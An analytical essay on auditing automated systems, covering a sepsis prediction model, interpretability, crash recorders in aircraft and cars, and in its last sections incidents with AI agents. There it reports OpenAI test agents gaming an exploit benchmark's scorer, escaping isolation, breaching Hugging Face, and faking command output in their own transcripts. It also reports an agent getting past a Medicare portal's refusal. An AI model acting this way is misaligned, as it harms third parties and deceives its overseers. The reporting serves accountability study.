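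*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of this spread may come from how researchers tested the model. Many use the highest score from a patient's whole stay, which counts a high score as a success even if it came too late to help.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, about 17 months after Wong and colleagues' study. This version is a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on data from its own patients. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still produced many alerts, most of them false. Its performance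 varied so much between institutions that the paper recommends each hospital test the model itself.

The second version is harder to interpret than the first and seems to predict sepsis better. But Epic changed the training data, the definition of sepsis and the type of model at the same time, so the added complexity may explain little of the improvement.

Michigan's researchers could test the sepsis model because they had access to the hospital's records of scores, diagnoses and treatment times. Patients had no such access, and a patient whose sepsis the model missed would seldom have known that it had scored her, so she could hardly have complained. The people who contested the model worked for a hospital that used it, and another hospital without researchers might never have found out that the model missed cases.

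### Does a doctor need to know how a tool works?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors don't generally require an explanation of how a treatment works, and shouldn't require one of software either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because careful studies show that they work. London thinks patients are safer with an opaque system that has passed rigorous tests than with a less accurate one that a doctor can understand.

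He also argues from medical history that relying on a plausible mechanism can be dangerous. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before a sudden death. The reasoning was clear and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a randomised trial then found that patients on the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

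London's argument fits the sepsis model well, since hospitals could have read its formula and still needed a test to learn that it missed most cases. The pneumonia model is a harder case for him, because it would have passed the usual test, which only checks predictions against old records. He could answer that this was the wrong test. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, then counting deaths. To test a pneumonia model that way, they would have to let it influence who gets a bed.

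That answer seems right, but medical AI rarely meets the standard it sets. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas the first sepsis model ranked patients well in some hospitals and no better than chance in others. An outside test in Michigan is therefore weaker evidence for a hospital in Texas than a drug trial would be.

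In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a hospital could not safely use a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, even with an AUC of 0.95, unless an expert could first understand and edit it. This is too strict as a general rule, since it would also exclude a model that had succeeded in a randomised trial. It makes more sense when the model can only be tested on old records, which is usually the case.

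### How much accuracy a readable model costs

London's comparison assumes that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and readability. Rudin disagrees when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, temperature and blood results. She argues that when many models fit such data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. A readable model may even be more accurate, because its developers can see mistakes in the data and fix them.

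Caruana and colleagues' results support her. The table gives each method's AUC on the pneumonia and readmission data.

| Method | Can a person follow it? | Pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes, if it has few enough terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
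| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and almost tied for first on the other task. The comparison leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of them. Some of the researchers had invented the method they were testing, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence.

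In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing machine learning with logistic regression for medical predictions. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. It did better only where the risk of bias was high, for instance because the researchers had tested it more leniently. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data from various fields, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

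Newer methods may open a gap in accuracy between opaque and inspectable models. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. They reported that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If that holds for hospital records, Rudin's claim will need revising for small datasets, which are common in medicine.

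An additive model of an X-ray would need a curve for each pixel, but the curve would mean nothing, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in another. Neural networks are much better at analyzing X-rays and other images. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, and in tests on photographs of birds these networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. A user can see which example the network matched to the image, but not always why the two matched. Free text is also difficult for additive models, because the meaning of a word in a clinical note depends on the words around it.

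The case for requiring a readable model is strong for a pneumonia score built from 46 facts, but weak for a program that checks X-rays for pneumonia. Hospitals that buy such X-ray programs have to rely on validation.

### Whether readers catch the mistakes

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that explanations of opaque medical models falsely reassure doctors. They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. If the colour falls on the patient's lung, a doctor may assume that the model responded to the same shadow she noticed, when it may have responded to something else in that area. They think developers can use such explanations to look for faults across many cases, but that nobody should rely on them for a single patient. They recommend thorough validation instead.

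Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some then got help from a model with a deliberate fault, such as diagnosing pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When a heat map accompanied the faulty diagnosis, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. This was not a significant improvement, even though the maps sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with pneumonia.

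Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, so Rudin could say that the experiment confirms her view. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test of her view, using readable models. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a regression model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

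People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when it was right. Some apartments had odd features, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted far too high a price for them. People who could see the weights corrected these errors less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd features. The difference went away when a message pointed out the unusual feature.

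These participants were members of the public judging one apartment after another, much like a doctor on a busy ward who gets a score for one patient. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, had the whole model, months to study it and a good knowledge of the disease. A fairer test of Rudin's position would give doctors an afternoon with a complete model and see whether they find a planted fault like the asthma rule. Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests that readability is most useful to specialists who check a model before a hospital adopts it.

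### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

A US rule briefly required companies to give hospitals information for this kind of check. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) sets the standards for certified health record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how its developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

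The disclosures were for the hospital's staff, not for patients. Staff could have learned from them that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders and how its developer had tested it, but not that its AUC on Michigan's wards would be 0.63.

ONC proposed abolishing these duties in December 2025 and has now done so in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 28 October. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes both the disclosures and the risk management requirements from 28 December 2026. ONC dropped 20 of the 34 other removals it had proposed, many of them after objections, but kept this one.

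ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. It also said the duties discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA doesn't review many of the prediction tools built into health records.

*Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. This is a good answer to ONC, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments give little reason to expect a doctor on a night shift to catch an error by reading about a model's training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy the model might.

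The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less power to insist. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, though it is unclear whether that would bring back any disclosures.

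Without the disclosures, hospitals will depend more on their own records of how a tool performs. A trial by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, shows how much such records can reveal. In six states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months. These records became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

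## Crash records in aircraft and cars

Many hospitals used a sepsis model without measuring how often it failed on their own wards. Airlines have less freedom to ignore failures, because the law requires every large airliner to carry two recorders built to survive a crash. Cars record crashes too, sometimes with video, but the manufacturer may hold the fullest record. In Florida, the relatives of a woman killed by a Tesla needed a lawsuit and a forensic engineer to get that record.

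### What an airliner records

The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude, engine power, control positions and autopilot commands. US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the last two hours of speech, radio calls and alarms on older models, and the last 25 hours on newer ones. The flight data can show that the nose dropped because a computer moved the tail, and the voice recording can show whether the pilots understood what was happening.

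After a crash, government investigators take both recorders. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part, with the manufacturer as an adviser. The manufacturer can therefore help interpret the data without controlling access to them. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit speech but not the recording.

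Annex 13 says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't be used to punish them. US law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but they have to build their own cases.

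Safety boards send recommendations to a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because they can't order changes to aircraft. The regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires the operators of every affected aircraft to inspect it, repair it or fly it differently by a deadline. One crash can therefore lead to a correction in thousands of aircraft, whereas each tribunal ruling against robodebt corrected a single debt.

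### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. It held 1,790 kinds of measurement from 19 flights.

The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, and the left one read about 21 degrees too high. A program called MCAS used only one sensor at a time. When the reading was high, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again. The flight recorder showed this happening more than 20 times. It also showed the same fault on the previous flight, whose crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

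MCAS was ordinary software with a simple rule, but Boeing didn't describe it in the pilots' manual. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for handling the fault to their flight manuals, but left the software unchanged. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading set off MCAS, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

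The recorders showed what MCAS had done, but investigators needed Boeing's design documents to learn why Boeing had thought it safe. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, and hadn't tested how they would cope with several other alarms at once. In November 2020 the FAA allowed flights again, on condition that operators installed new software. MCAS now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree by too much, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

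The first warning reached pilots within nine days, but the repair took two years, and 157 people died in between. Separately, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal with prosecutors over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

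According to Electrek (2025), which is highly critical of Tesla, the car's computer combined video, sensor readings and other data into what Tesla calls a snapshot, sent this file to Tesla within about three minutes, and then deleted its own copy. Tesla can use such a file to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems detected and commanded before a crash.

Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. They began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla handed over camera footage and some logs but said it had never received the full snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers, which the plaintiffs didn't obtain until August 2024. Tesla and the plaintiffs inspected the computers together that October. Tesla still produced no snapshot, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole file and found that the car had sent it to Tesla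 after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives both sides' explanations. Tesla said its system normally lists each snapshot under an identifier for the car's computer, then stores the contents under an identifier for the trip. The company said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had sent nothing. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had known about the file from the start, that someone there had tried to delete it, and that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it.

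Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of bad faith. She refused to declare Tesla the loser or to rule that Autopilot was defective, partly because the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data. The Spokesman-Review reported that Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Tesla software engineer couldn't explain at the trial how the data had been deleted or moved.

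Even if Tesla's account is true, the plaintiffs needed the car's computers, which the police had kept, to disprove its claim that no snapshot had arrived. If the owner had scrapped the car, the plaintiffs could not have shown that Tesla's search was mistaken. Air crash investigators avoid this problem by taking the recorder themselves.

### What the data showed

The data helped each party. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no warning of these obstacles, and its emergency brakes never came on.

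Here is the last part of the drive. The radar distance is the plaintiffs' claim, and the other two times come from the agreed facts. The remaining figures assume a steady 62 mph.

| Event | Time before impact | Distance from the Tahoe |
|---|---|---|
| Message that cruise control won't brake while the driver is accelerating | 66 seconds | over a mile |
| Radar detects the Tahoe | at least 3.8 seconds | over 350 feet |
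| Autopilot shuts down and shows a visual alert | 1.65 seconds | about 150 feet |

At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 136 feet before braking, and the car then needs roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road. An alarm at 350 feet could therefore have been early enough for McGee to stop if he had looked up at once, but the alert at 150 feet was too late.

The logs also covered McGee's earlier driving. If a driver ignored several warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes later. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

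Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, argued that a one-week ban after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that earlier bans would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom called the objection persuasive but let the jury hear Moore. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a one-week ban.

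Tesla's best evidence was what McGee said. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. A log can't show whether he would have, because it records only the drive that took place.

Tesla tried to show, with tests of three other 2019 cars, that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Bloom excluded the daytime tests, in which a car approached another from behind at 25 mph. She allowed the night tests, run at about 60 mph, although the testers had left the cars' driver assistance off. Whether that made the tests unfair depended on how much of Autopilot was still working while McGee pressed the accelerator, which the two sides disputed.

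### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School (2025).

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that liability for reckless drivers would discourage carmakers from adding safety features. It also objected to the evidence about the missing snapshot. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data couldn't justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the handling showed Tesla knew its design was defective. Tesla pointed out that one of the plaintiffs' experts had told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

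This seems to be Tesla's strongest argument for a new trial, because misplacing a file in 2023 can't have made a car built in 2019 more dangerous. But if courts keep such evidence from juries and only order companies to repay costs, a company has little to lose by searching carelessly for data that could hurt it.

Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

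The verdict compensates two families but doesn't change any other car. Regulators had an earlier chance to make carmakers change their systems. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't respond, and it says the road safety regulator, NHTSA, rejected the recommendation. Tesla's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a country road with junctions.

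In December 2023, more than four years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla recalled its cars following NHTSA's own investigation. The recall still didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA counted 20 further crashes and opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

### Two kinds of recorder for cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it. The data include speed, braking, and the state of the accelerator and airbags. US rules long required recorders to cover the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. A rule from December 2024 raises this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The European Union has required a recorder in every new car since July 2024.

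An event data recorder alone would have favoured Tesla, because it would have shown McGee accelerating and failing to brake, but not that the car had detected the Tahoe.

In the US, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access them. EU law makes the data available to authorities for accident research but forbids the recorder to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. This restriction protects privacy but makes the recorder less useful to someone contesting who caused a particular crash.

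UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car on motorways without the driver watching the road. It requires a different kind of record, a "data storage system for automated driving", which logs the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The log shows whether the person or the system was driving, including on trips without a crash. It needn't contain images or a list of the objects the car detected. The regulation doesn't cover driver assistance like McGee's, where the human is always responsible.

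In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft keeps the data store and also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and report serious safety problems to the authorities. That brings cars closer to aviation, where a fault in one aircraft is a warning about the rest. European AI law separately requires logging for high-risk systems.

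### What a log can't explain

A good log can establish what a system's sensors measured, which mode it was in, and what it commanded and when, but it may not show why these things happened. When the Ethiopian Airlines sensor failed, its reading jumped to about 75 degrees. Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB had the same recorder data, but the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

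Neural networks widen the gap between recording what a system did and explaining why. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The log showed that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and had classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It didn't show why the network classified her as a vehicle. Engineers who have saved the exact input and software version can rerun the scene without the bicycle, but even that may not reveal a reason that a person could understand.

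The NTSB could identify faults without knowing that reason. The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever its classification of her changed, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, because its designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. People had written both rules, and Uber changed them after the crash.

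Courts often don't need to know how the network produced its output either. A Florida jury may ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads, it didn't make drivers pay enough attention, and it didn't brake for obstacles outside its lane. The jury could judge the first two from the manual and the logs of McGee's strikeouts. For the third, it mattered that the car had detected the Tahoe and hadn't braked, whatever had happened inside the network.

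The log did not record why Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before impact. This omission was avoidable even with an opaque neural network, because designers can require the software to store a code for the cause of each shutdown, as the UN rules do for automated driving.

Explaining the network matters more for repairs. Boeing's engineers could read the rule in MCAS and make it compare two sensors. A carmaker whose network mistakes a person for a vehicle may have to retrain it and then rely on validation to find out whether the mistake is gone.

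In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" that continuously records its sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without one, investigators couldn't discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. The box would help, for example, if a care robot knocked over a resident who couldn't remember the fall. But it would also record the resident's private life every day. Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras, and a care home resident has a stronger reason to object, because the robot would be recording them at home rather than at work.

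## Reconstructing what AI agents did

AI agents already have a rough version of the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka wanted for robots. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The developer can save every step in a transcript, including the agent's tool calls (requests to run a command or open a page) and their results. The agent may also leave behind changed files and messages to other agents.

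Many agents also write a chain of thought before they act. For example, an agent may write that a page is blocked, list some ways around the block and pick one. The model under investigation wrote this text, even though it looks like a record of reasons. If a transcript shows that an agent opened a file on another company's server, investigators may be able to confirm it from the server's own log. They have no similar way to confirm a chain of thought, which may be as unreliable as the reasons judges write after they have decided.

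### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can use a particular weakness to attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models had reduced safeguards, which let the company measure their full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

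OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They left notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software, and used the same service to reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its systems and copy private data.

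Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, when neither it nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the companies identified the attacker by comparing records.

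OpenAI stopped the test that day and shut down the research model by 25 July. It could have acted sooner, because its systems had been recording agents leaving notes for each other since May. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found the notes after a security alert on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

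OpenAI has since expanded an automated system that reads agents' chains of thought and alerts staff. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the outside investigators did not check that claim.

### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received during six days at OpenAI's offices:

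- about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought,
- a copy of the agents' main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files,
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers,
- free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, which the company had locked away. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded.

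OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues say that any removals important to their conclusions are noted in the text. They took no fee, but they admit that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

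METR had wanted something closer to an air crash investigation, in which investigators take the flight recorders and decide for themselves what to ask. According to The Decoder, METR argued that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Even then, METR would not be a complete forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question a company and judge its conduct but can't impose consequences.

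### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check how complete their set of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimate that the set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Resets of the agents' computing environments seem to explain some of the gaps, and an unknown share of the transcripts appear to break off early.

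The agents' goal was harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The explanation for what the agents did depends on their chains of thought. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code as proof that it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate these codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained without a break-in, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting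 the codes they had calculated.

Someone who saw only the tool calls would see agents copying private test data and probably conclude that the agents wanted the answers. The chains of thought explain why agents kept going when they could already calculate the codes.

The evidence for the exact mix of motives is weaker. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. However, a language model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

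One finding doesn't depend on anything the agents wrote about their motives. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. A task that no model had solved was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board.

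The investigators also don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or what the agents would have done with more time. The behaviour may have come from training. OpenAI says it reviewed old training records and found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for tampering with its surroundings, but no outsider has checked this.

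### False entries and unreliable readers

The agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts, so many also looked for ways to falsify them. Some made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they noticed was a small, obvious test, such as a command that returned the wrong word. They found no large-scale forgery but can't rule it out, since a good forgery would be hard to see.

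OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitoring software read. This claim is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

Horizon had a similar weakness, because Fujitsu's staff could add transactions that looked like a sub-postmaster's. In this case, the agents under investigation could alter their own records. The sealed commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed would help with part of this problem. If OpenAI had published one every few minutes, nobody could have changed an older entry without detection. But commitments wouldn't help detect an entry that was false when the system first stored it. An investigator can catch that only with a second log on a machine the agent can't reach, such as Hugging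 Face's server.

The agents showed much less interest in falsifying their chains of thought. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their chains of thought. As a result, the evidence was unusually frank. Agents described plans to deceive the scorer and acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits.

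There was also too much of it to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The model produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

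GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced this doubt by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's software read its transcripts.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face had its own logs and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned of a smaller break-in only because OpenAI told it.

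On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending requested information from a Medicare statistics portal. The portal refused the request, but the agent found a way around the refusal and reached files that were not public. The agent was not serving a customer, and BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the incident happened during a training exercise. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

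Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who knew what and when, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian time, so the break-in is dated 19 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of past training and test runs |
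| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | The government's announcement appears in the Australian press |

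Twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email, and OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least the last four. The government took another nine days to inform its senior officials.

OpenAI's logs were of some use to Services Australia, which might otherwise never have heard of the incident. Its staff took only four days to confirm the weakness after reading the email. But the agency had to rely on OpenAI to search its own records, recognise the problem and report it. At first, it also had to take OpenAI's word that the agent hadn't seen anyone's medical records, which was the fact that mattered most to the public.

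The agency could test that claim against the portal's access log, if it still had one. Many organisations delete such logs after a fixed period. If the portal's log went back only 60 days, the entries for June would have disappeared before OpenAI's email arrived. A developer that finds such an incident could help by immediately sending the institution the times of access, the network addresses its agent used and a list of the files the agent opened. The institution could then save the matching entries and look for anything the developer had left out. OpenAI's email did offer a briefing and "supporting evidence".

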